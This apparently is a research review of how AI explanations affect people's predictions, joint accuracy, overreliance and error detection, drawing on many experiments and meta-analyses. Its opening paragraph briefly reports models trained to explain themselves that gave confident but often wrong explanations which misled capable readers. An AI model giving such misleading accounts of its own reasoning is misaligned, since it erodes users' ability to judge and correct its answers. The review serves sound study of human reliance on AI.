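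When a language model does the predicting, large gains can also come from information about the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), step-by-step reasoning from a Llama model improved a language model's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points. The same reasoning improved its predictions of other models' answers by 18 points, so most of the benefit was not specific to Llama. Training a model to explain itself does not guarantee useful explanations either. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), trained models gave confident, specific and often wrong explanations, which helped weak simulators but misled strong ones.

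### Whether more faithful explanations give better understanding

Researchers often score explanation methods on faithfulness and assume that a higher score means better understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by varying faithfulness. A simulated AI sorted wavy curves into two classes according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had bumps of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the stretch that mattered. Four groups saw heatmaps that overlapped with that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each of the 200 participants had 20 training trials with feedback, then predicted the AI's class for 20 more curves without feedback.

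| Overlap with the stretch that mattered | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | People who could describe the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 100%, but going down to 55% made little further difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a plausible range from a 15-point loss in accuracy to a 2-point gain. This comparison matters because real explanation methods may well differ by about as much as 85% differs from 100%.

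The averages combine very different individual scores. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right, so less faithful heatmaps reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI. Only 12 of the 23 successful people could describe the pattern correctly. In the group with the worst heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were barely better than chance.

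These results support only a weak version of the assumption. If people depend on an explanation to find the rule, most of them will be left guessing when it often points to the wrong place. Above some level, though, extra faithfulness may add little, and even perfect faithfulness is not enough to make a model predictable. The exact weights of Arora and colleagues' linear model did not help people predict it. Their most useful explanation came from a student model that agreed with BERT on only 88% of reviews, but its word list was short and applied to every review. Chen and colleagues point out that a network's complete list of weights is perfectly faithful but almost useless to a human reader. Colin and colleagues had earlier found no clear link between faithfulness scores and how well people predicted the model in image tasks, although the methods they compared also differed in appearance.

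Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so they couldn't tell whether poor heatmaps were worse than none. Their AI was also always right, so the experiment didn't test whether a faithful heatmap would help people spot a mistake.

People can also misread an accurate explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. When a feature had lowered the score, four of them assumed that the sign and size of its attribution showed how changing the feature would affect the score. A feature attribution does not support that counterfactual inference. Suppose a model favours applicants with a moderate number of loans. The number of loans counts against someone with none and against someone with ten, but another loan would help only the person with none.

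In a follow-up experiment with 316 people, some questions could not be answered from the explanation, and the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw feature attributions recognised only 29% of these questions, although they got 68% of the answerable ones right. People who saw curves showing how one applicant's score would change as a single feature varied recognised 16%. Other groups first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation and supplied another explanation that could answer it. In the test, without the chatbot, they recognised 66% of the unanswerable questions with feature attributions and 61% with the curves. Their accuracy on the answerable questions about feature attributions also rose, to 80%, so they were not simply choosing "cannot tell" more often. Practice with a chatbot that only pointed out the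 limits helped less, with recognition reaching 50% for feature attributions and 34% for the curves.

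## Accuracy of a person and a model working together

Most people who use a model care more about making accurate decisions than about predicting the model's answers, and early experiments suggested that explanations improved their accuracy. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes that other crowd workers had written. Each group had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

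| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar training reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap of the ten words with the largest weights | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

People were more accurate when they saw a heatmap with the model's answer than when they saw the answer alone, but a one-sentence statement of the model's accuracy helped slightly more, even though it explained nothing. Even the best group was 12 points less accurate than the model alone, which scored 87.0%, so using the model alone was better for anyone who only wanted to sort the reviews correctly.

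The random placebo heatmap had shown that people could improve just by agreeing more often with a model this good. They followed its answer 79% of the time with the real heatmap and 73% with the random one. Even a false statement that the model was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, made them follow it more. This effect mostly disappeared when the statement added that the model was right 5 times out of 10. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) separated Lai and Tan's results by whether the model was right or wrong and noticed that people accepted its answers more often in both cases.

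Bansal and colleagues found the same problem in other experiments that had reported benefits from explanations. When a paper had several experiments, they used the one in which people and the model performed most similarly.

| Task | Measure | Person alone | Person with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (a follow-up by Lai and colleagues) | Accuracy | 54.6% | 74.0% | 86.3% |
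| Whether someone's income is above $50,000 | Accuracy | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Fat content of meals | Accuracy | 46% | 74% | 75% |
| Risk of low blood oxygen | AUC (higher is better) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| House prices | Average error | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher risk score than one without it. In every row, people did much better with the model's help than without it, but worse than the model alone. The same was true in an experiment on loan defaults. For a trivia game, the researchers didn't report the model's exact score but mentioned that it beat top players. Bansal and colleagues found one possible exception, a 2005 experiment on book recommendations, but it didn't compare explanations with anything as simple as showing the book's title.

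### Complementary performance as a goal

Bansal and colleagues argued that researchers should aim for complementary performance instead. If accuracy is all that matters, there is no reason to involve a person who lowers it.

This standard is too strict for some uses. Law or ethics may require a person to make the final decision, as in bail hearings, and then it is useful to know whether the person decides better with the model than without it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this improvement "human augmentation" and uses "synergy" for beating both the person and the model. It also points out that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, provided the person prevents rare but very harmful errors. Average accuracy does not capture this benefit because it counts a missed tumour and a false alarm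 equally.

Whether complementary performance is possible depends on how much the person's and the model's mistakes overlap. Suppose a person gets 65% of two-way choices right and a model gets 75%. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in about 9% of cases (0.35 × 0.25), so always picking the right answer when they disagree would give 91% accuracy. But if the person gets every case wrong that the model gets wrong, choosing between their answers can give at most 75%, the same as the model alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that a person and a model can also arrive at an answer that neither of them had proposed. This is another way to gain accuracy when there are more than two options.

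### When the model is about as good as the person

Bansal and colleagues' own experiment gave explanations a better chance than the earlier ones had, because the model was only about as accurate as people. The experiment had 1,626 participants, about 100 in each group, and compared three ways of explaining an answer:

- **Top-1** gave the evidence for the model's answer, for example by highlighting the most positive words in a review that the model called positive.
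- **Top-2** also gave the evidence for the model's second choice, in another colour.
- **Adaptive** explanations gave only the evidence for the model's answer when its confidence was high, and added the evidence for its second choice when its confidence was low.

For the beer and book reviews, the highlights came from LIME. Participants in a pilot study had complained about the quality of the explanations, so the researchers added a version in which a researcher picked a short, convincing phrase for each side. For the LSAT, all the explanations came from a researcher. The averages below are approximate and come mostly from *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022).

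| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| Model alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Person with the model's answer and confidence | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| The same, plus Top-1 explanation | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
| The same, plus Top-2 explanation | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| The same, plus adaptive explanation from LIME | 88% | 92% | – |
| The same, plus adaptive explanation from a researcher | 89.5% | 91% | 70% |

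Every group that had the model's help was more accurate than either the model or people working alone, so complementary performance is achievable. But none of the explanations led to significantly higher accuracy than showing people only the model's answer and confidence, and the largest difference in either direction was about 1.5 points.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, Top-1 explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, they helped even when the model was wrong, raising accuracy by about 5% over showing only the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most people could easily see the model's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in the book task said they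 had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% in the LSAT task.

The adaptive explanations are a good test of whether making people suspicious at the right time is enough. Of the model's 8 mistakes on each set of 50 reviews, 7 were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Showing both sides of those 25 made people agree with the model less often. However, the model was right on 18 of them, so suspicious people still had to work out which answers to reject, and the explanations did not make them noticeably better at that.

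Few participants seem to have used explanations to check the model. Of the 138 who mentioned using the explanation in their comments, 17 said they had used it to judge the AI's reasoning, and 29 said it had helped them skim the text. In the beer task, 70% of participants who saw the researcher's explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

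Highlighting words in a review might not help people, because they can already read the review. In a 2025 reanalysis of the beer and book data, Guo and colleagues estimated that even an ideal decision-maker would gain almost nothing by combining any of the explanations with the decisions people had made without them. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against explanations in general, because they might help in a task where people lack information that an explanation could supply. But explanations also did not raise accuracy on the LSAT questions, which were much harder for people.

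Bansal and colleagues also acknowledge that all their participants saw the model's answer before they could work out their own, which may have anchored them to it.

### Similar results on other tasks

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) tested explanatory rules from the Anchor method on 300 crowd workers. Half used a few personal details to judge whether someone had a high income, and the other half judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The model was correct about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending.

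When predicting income, people alone were right about 64% of the time. They scored about 70% with the model's answer and about 73% with both the answer and the rule, but the gain from adding the rule was not statistically significant. When predicting reoffending, neither the answer nor the rule made a significant difference to accuracy.

Only 14 of the 200 people who had the model's help did better than the model. Ten of them had seen only the model's answer, and the other four had also seen the rule.

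Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of income task to test whether people would do better if they knew when to trust the model. In their main experiment, 72 crowd workers averaged 65% accuracy on their own. The model averaged only 75% because the researchers had deliberately included many cases on which its confidence was low. People who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, as they should have, but their final accuracy did not improve.

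This happened because people and the model found the same cases hard. When the model was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so they had few answers to switch. When it was unsure, people were even less accurate than it was, so replacing its answer with their own did not help. The researchers had tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status, the most informative detail, from the model. But the model was still 83% accurate on ordinary cases without it, compared with 84% with it, so knowing it gave people little to contribute.

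In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of SHAP values. The chart did not help people trust the right answers, and their accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower than with the model's answer alone. Only nine people saw the chart, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

Experiments since 2025 have produced similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered each question again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction outperformed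 the AI. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation, and lower among those who read one that a language model had written to be either more persuasive or less persuasive.

Better confidence scores may be a more reliable way to achieve complementary performance, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared simulated advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Complementary performance was more common when the separation was better. The study measured separation as the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and each 0.1 increase in this probability went with a gain in accuracy about 2 points larger. Since the advisers were equally accurate, the larger gains came from people knowing better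 which answers to doubt.

### How meta-analyses combine the results

An experiment with 50 or 100 people in each group can easily miss a difference of a few points. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate the average effect more precisely. It first converts their results to a common scale, because a 3-point difference may be large on one test and small on another.

The usual scale is Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in units of their standard deviation, corrected for small samples:

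g = (M₁ − M₂)/s × (1 − 3/(4N − 9))

M₁ and M₂ are the groups' average scores, s is the standard deviation of individual scores within the groups, and N is the total number of people. In Alufaisan and colleagues' income task, people averaged 73% with the explanation and 70% without it, the standard deviation was about 10.6 points, and the two groups had 100 people in total. The difference is 0.284 standard deviations, which the correction lowers slightly to g = 0.28. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who saw the explanation would outscore someone who did not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the explanation had no effect.

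Experiments on explanations differ in their tasks, models and participants, so meta-analyses usually assume that the true effect varies from experiment to experiment, and they estimate its average. To measure this variation, called heterogeneity, researchers calculate Q, a weighted sum of the squared distances between each result and the average. If every experiment had the same true effect, Q would be about equal to the number of results minus one. The statistic I² is the share of Q above that number, and it estimates how much of the variation in results is due to something other than chance.

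Schemmer and colleagues found 11 comparisons between people who saw an AI's answer with an explanation and people who saw the answer alone. The average effect of adding an explanation was small and not statistically significant (g = 0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). The results varied more than chance would predict (Q = 23.24, compared with about 10 expected by chance), and an estimated 57% of the variation came from real differences between the comparisons (I²). The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new experiment would probably fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so the next explanation tested could be quite harmful or quite useful.

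The meta-analysis covered only nine articles. The largest benefit came from an experiment on insulin doses in which just 15 people saw example-based explanations. Schemmer and colleagues also counted confidence scores as explanations, so 2 of the 11 comparisons did not test explanations in the sense used here. This definition also meant that they could not include Bansal and colleagues' results, because everyone who had the model's help in that experiment saw its confidence.

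People who saw AI answers with explanations did much better than people who had no AI (g = 0.59). The gain was large for text (0.72) and absent for tables of data (0.01). But seven of the eight results for tables came from tasks in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. The difference may be due more to how hard those outcomes are to predict than to whether the data were text or tables.

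### People and AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues asked the broader question of whether people and AI together do better than either does alone. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07) but considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64).

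The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain over both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, adding people produced a loss (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
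|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at telling when the AI is wrong. Someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for overruling a model that can. If so, it is hardest to help people with explanations on the tasks where they need the most help.

Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers should put less effort into these features and more into choosing suitable tasks and dividing the work sensibly. But their data are not ideal for judging explanations. The experiments with and without explanations also differed in many other ways, and heterogeneity was high (I² = 97.7%), so an effect of explanations could be hard to see. The average also combines experiments that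 told participants the correct answers with experiments that did not, which may matter. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found better results for explanations in the few experiments that gave the correct answers.

### The effect of adding an explanation

Haag gives a more direct estimate, from 33 experiments in 27 articles. An AI's answer with an explanation raised accuracy by g = 0.52 over no help but by only g = 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16) over the AI's answer alone, so most of the benefit comes from the answer.

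An effect of 0.09 is statistically significant but small. If individual accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the effect is about 0.9 percentage points. Someone who saw the explanation would outscore someone who did not about 52.5% of the time.

The estimate was stable when Haag removed any one experiment. Five unusual results caused much of the disagreement among the results. Removing them lowered I² from 50% to 15% and left the average at about 0.10, so most of the results were consistent with a small benefit.

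Haag also rated each experiment's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting had distorted the result. Common concerns were that researchers had not described how they assigned participants to groups, or had excluded some of them afterwards.

| Risk of bias | Number of experiments | Gain from adding an explanation (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
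| High | 4 | 0.28 |

(The number of experiments covers the whole meta-analysis, including some that had no group with the AI's answer alone.) The effect in the low-risk experiments was not significant (interval −0.04 to 0.14). Without the high-risk experiments, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). Four experiments are too few to prove that poor methods caused the larger effects, but the pattern suggests that 0.09 is more likely too high than too low. The standard for low risk was also not very demanding, because Haag did not mark down experiments whose only fault was the lack of a published analysis plan.

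The type of explanation made no detectable difference. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02. Only the figure for feature attributions was significantly above zero, but this doesn't show that they work better than the others, because the intervals for the other two were wide (from −0.26 to 0.21 for counterfactuals) and the differences between the three were well within what chance would produce. Haag's explanation is that the effect depends on how well the presentation suits the task. For example, a hypothetical change to the input might help someone explore how to get a loan but distract someone who has to classify cases quickly.

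Some of the comparison groups saw the AI's confidence as well as its answer, so 0.09 is not exactly the gain over a bare prediction. The meta-analysis also leaves out most of the research. Of 235 articles that reported how people performed with one of these types of explanation, Haag excluded 208, for these reasons:

| Reason for exclusion | Articles |
|---|---|
| No comparison group without explanations | 82 |
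| Unsuitable design, such as giving the same people several kinds of help | 47 |
| Results not scored as right or wrong, such as price estimates | 37 |
| Explanations not shown during the task itself | 19 |
| People predicted the model's output instead of making a decision | 15 |
| Missing standard deviation | 8 |

Most of these exclusions make the comparison cleaner, but they also limit what we can conclude from it. An explanation that teaches people something they can use later without the AI would not count, nor would one that saves time without changing accuracy. Haag also didn't look for explanations written in ordinary language, which have become much more common with language models.

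A more serious limitation for studying error detection is that all three meta-analyses pool overall accuracy, which can stay the same even when people catch far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

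## Accepting wrong answers that come with an explanation

Even when researchers look separately at the model's mistakes, a high rate of overreliance doesn't mean that explanations caused it. Suppose a model gets a question wrong, and researchers count how many people in each of four groups give the same wrong answer (the figures are made up):

| What people see with the question | Share who give the model's wrong answer |
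|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% |
| The model's answer | 60% |
| The answer and an explanation with no useful content | 64% |
| The answer and a real explanation | 68% |

Overreliance in the last group is 68%, but 35% of people would have made the mistake anyway. Seeing the model's answer adds 25 percentage points, and the explanation adds only 8. Half of those 8 points come from having an explanation, whatever it contains.

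People's feeling of trust in an AI, which researchers measure with questionnaires, predicts their behaviour only weakly. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people judge from students' records who would graduate and who would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. The correlation between reported trust and how often people agreed with the AI was 0.25, so trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement. Sun found a similar correlation (0.26) between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they used its explanations.

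Explanations also affected trust and overreliance differently. Among people who made their own decision before seeing the AI's answer, those with explanations reported slightly more trust than those without (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5). Among people who saw the AI's answer straight away, those with explanations reported slightly less trust (3.09 against 3.25). Explanations did not significantly change overreliance in either group.

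### Wrong advice without an explanation

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how strongly an answer alone can mislead people. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that language models tend to make up, and the AI they used was wrong almost every time. None of the experiments included explanations, so the results don't show what effect explaining the advice would have.

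In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. People who could consult it declined 6% and 3% of the time. The other three experiments put money at stake for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". These are the results of the fourth experiment, which had 843 participants:

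| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Across these three experiments, people with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. The AI's answers therefore replaced some that people would have got right, as well as many they would have left blank. One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI raised it from 37.7 to 73.5 with money at stake and from 29.6 to 75.9 without.

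With money at stake, people asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and got more answers right. But under the payment rule, the averages in the table still come to a loss of about 36 cents over six questions with the AI, compared with 3 cents without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request, and "I don't know" answers almost disappeared again.

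### What an explanation adds to the answer

Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers on some tasks but not on others. More recent results are also mixed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Written explanations improved overall accuracy and raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. But they did not help people catch errors, since people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which is no clear change.

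Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) found a more harmful effect in a pilot study with 121 people, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants decided whether to lend money to applicants. Some saw only the AI's recommendation, and others also saw how much profit or loss the AI expected from each option. Those who saw the forecasts tended to follow the AI more often, especially when it was wrong. The same model produced both the forecasts and the recommendations, so when it misjudged an applicant, its forecast also favored the wrong decision.

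A third group saw how important each feature was to the model in general. This group followed the AI less than the group with forecasts did, but the explanation was the same for every applicant, so it could not have shown anyone which recommendations to reject.

### Why an explanation might make a wrong answer more convincing

People may accept wrong answers because they take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Researchers can test this with placebo explanations, which are worded like reasons but give no useful information. The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. For a small job, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

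Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. The app recommended salad for lunch. One version gave no explanations, another gave real ones, and a third gave placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

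| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With groups this small, a difference of 4 against 0 would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The placebo also contained a promise that people would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and some participants said this had influenced them. The random highlights that Lai and Tan tested contained no such promise, so they are better evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can increase agreement.

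Information unrelated to whether an answer is right can also reassure people. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants the AI's separate price assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the AI more often, even though the researchers had set its accuracy at 75% whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions.

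In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people given explanations looked at them instead of at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. Reading the explanations seems to have replaced some checking, but it did not lead people to accept more advice.

People may also accept wrong answers because they **anchor** on the first answer they see. If this were the main problem, having people decide before they see the AI's answer should reduce overreliance, and some earlier experiments found that it did. But Spillner and colleagues found that people who decided first accepted more of the AI's wrong answers, with or without explanations. They suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's suggestion.

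Deciding first may also help less when the explanation addresses the person's own choice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some people decided first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who read an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice.

**Confirmation** occurs when an explanation seems to support an answer because it matches what the person expects. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that people find matching highlights reassuring and often explain away the ones that don't match.

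Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested part of this idea with an image classifier in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. People underestimated the classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurate it actually was, so they were judging it partly by how sensible its explanations looked. But the experiment measured beliefs about accuracy, and someone can believe a model is generally accurate and still reject a particular wrong answer.

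Explanations could make people miss mistakes by giving them too much to read. Jakubik and colleagues think this is the likely reason that, in an earlier study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its mistakes than people who could not. But having too much to read doesn't always make people more trusting. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from programs that choose actions according to explicit beliefs and goals. Full explanations lowered reported trust compared with no explanation, and the researchers suspect that they were too long or complex.

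These causes can occur together, and few experiments separate them. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people may also accept an answer because checking it would take too much effort.

### Which explanations help, and for whom

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared four kinds of explanation with showing the model's prediction alone. They recruited 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Each person judged 32 cases, answering once before seeing the model's prediction and again afterwards.

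The explanations were feature importance (how much the model used each feature in general), feature contribution (how much each feature contributed to the prediction in the case at hand), similar past cases, and counterfactual explanations.

Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model better, recognise when it was uncertain, and calibrate their trust, which means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. On the more familiar task, feature contribution provided more of these benefits than the other explanations, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust. On the forest task, many of the explanations provided none of these benefits. A follow-up, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that feature contribution still had an advantage on the familiar task when the model was more complex.

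Familiarity with the subject could plausibly explain the difference, because people need some knowledge of a subject to notice that a model is giving a feature too much weight. But the two tasks also differed in other ways, and people who think they know about reoffending may not be able to predict it.

Experience with AI may matter too. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched to the AI's answer after first giving a different one:

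| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text explanation, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text explanation, some AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, some AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience almost as often when they were wrong as when they were right. People with experience were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had text, but bar charts misled them more often than not. Since the researchers could not assign experience at random, other differences between the groups may explain this result.

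### When accepting a wrong answer is a bad decision

Guo and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer can be sensible if the model was likely to be right. Fok and Weld call the usual definition of appropriate reliance **outcome-graded reliance**, because it judges each decision by whether the AI turned out to be right. They imagine two identical loan applications. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. By this definition, accepting the prediction was appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, even though nobody could have told them apart.

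They prefer **strategy-graded reliance**, which is judged by whether the person followed the answer more likely to be right, their own or the AI's, given what the person could know at the time. For example, a camera's automatic exposure usually works well but often fails in snow. A photographer who knows this and leaves it on in snow makes an error of strategy. A beginner who has no reason to expect the problem gets the same bad photograph but makes only an error of outcome.

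Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants in the film experiments were not delegating sensibly, because the AI was almost always wrong. But participants who were used to AI being right had some reason to expect the same here. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. So some of the overreliance was probably an error of outcome only.

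People probably also accepted some wrong answers because they used a poor strategy. Those who remembered the right answer had a good reason to reject the AI's. People also did better when money was at stake, even though the AI's advice was no better, which suggests that some could have been more careful all along.

When explanations lead people to accept more of a model's answers, their decisions can improve overall even though they also accept more of its wrong answers. Accepting an answer becomes a mistake in strategy when the case or the explanation gives people good reason to think the model is wrong.

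Strategy-graded reliance is harder to measure because researchers must estimate how likely the person and the model each were to be right, given the information available. It also doesn't settle how to treat rare but serious mistakes. If a model is nearly always right, accepting every answer may maximise accuracy, but someone whose job is to catch the model's errors would then catch none.

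## Finding wrong predictions and faulty models

Catching a model's errors can mean spotting a wrong prediction, as when a moderator checks whether the model was right to flag a post. It can also mean finding a systematic fault, such as reliance on a spurious correlation, which a company would want to know about before deciding whether to use the model.

Finding wrong predictions and finding faulty models are different tasks, and an explanation can help with one but not the other. When the film review model correctly labels "Early Hitchcock thriller" as positive, the +3.0 for "Hitchcock" is good evidence that the model is faulty, even though the prediction is right. If a better model labels "A brilliant cure for insomnia" as positive because of the word "brilliant", the prediction is wrong, but the explanation reveals no fault in the model because "brilliant" is usually a sensible word to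 rely on.

The two jobs also differ because an auditor can look at many cases and needs to notice the flaw only once, while a moderator has to judge each case separately.

### Correcting a single wrong prediction

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing how a simple model works helps people correct its large mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same prediction from a linear model. Some also saw the model's formula, which used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight.

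The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. So the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, whose two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But people who saw a formula of either length stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the invented apartment than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, had the same result. Both experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced. People who had no model estimated its price best, and people who saw a formula did worse than those who saw only the prediction.

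Anchoring could explain part of this. Participants had to guess the model's output before giving their own price, and their guess stayed on the screen. Those who knew the formula correctly guessed a high number, while the others tended to assume the model would allow for the strange layout and guessed lower. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage.

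The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and people who saw the formula again did worse, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a red message on the strange apartments pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, seeing the formula made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the numbers in the formula had overloaded people and distracted them from the layout. This is plausible, but the message also included an instruction to consider the layout, which hints that the predicted price is wrong. The message could therefore have cancelled out some other effect, such as people finding a high price more justified because they could see how it was calculated.

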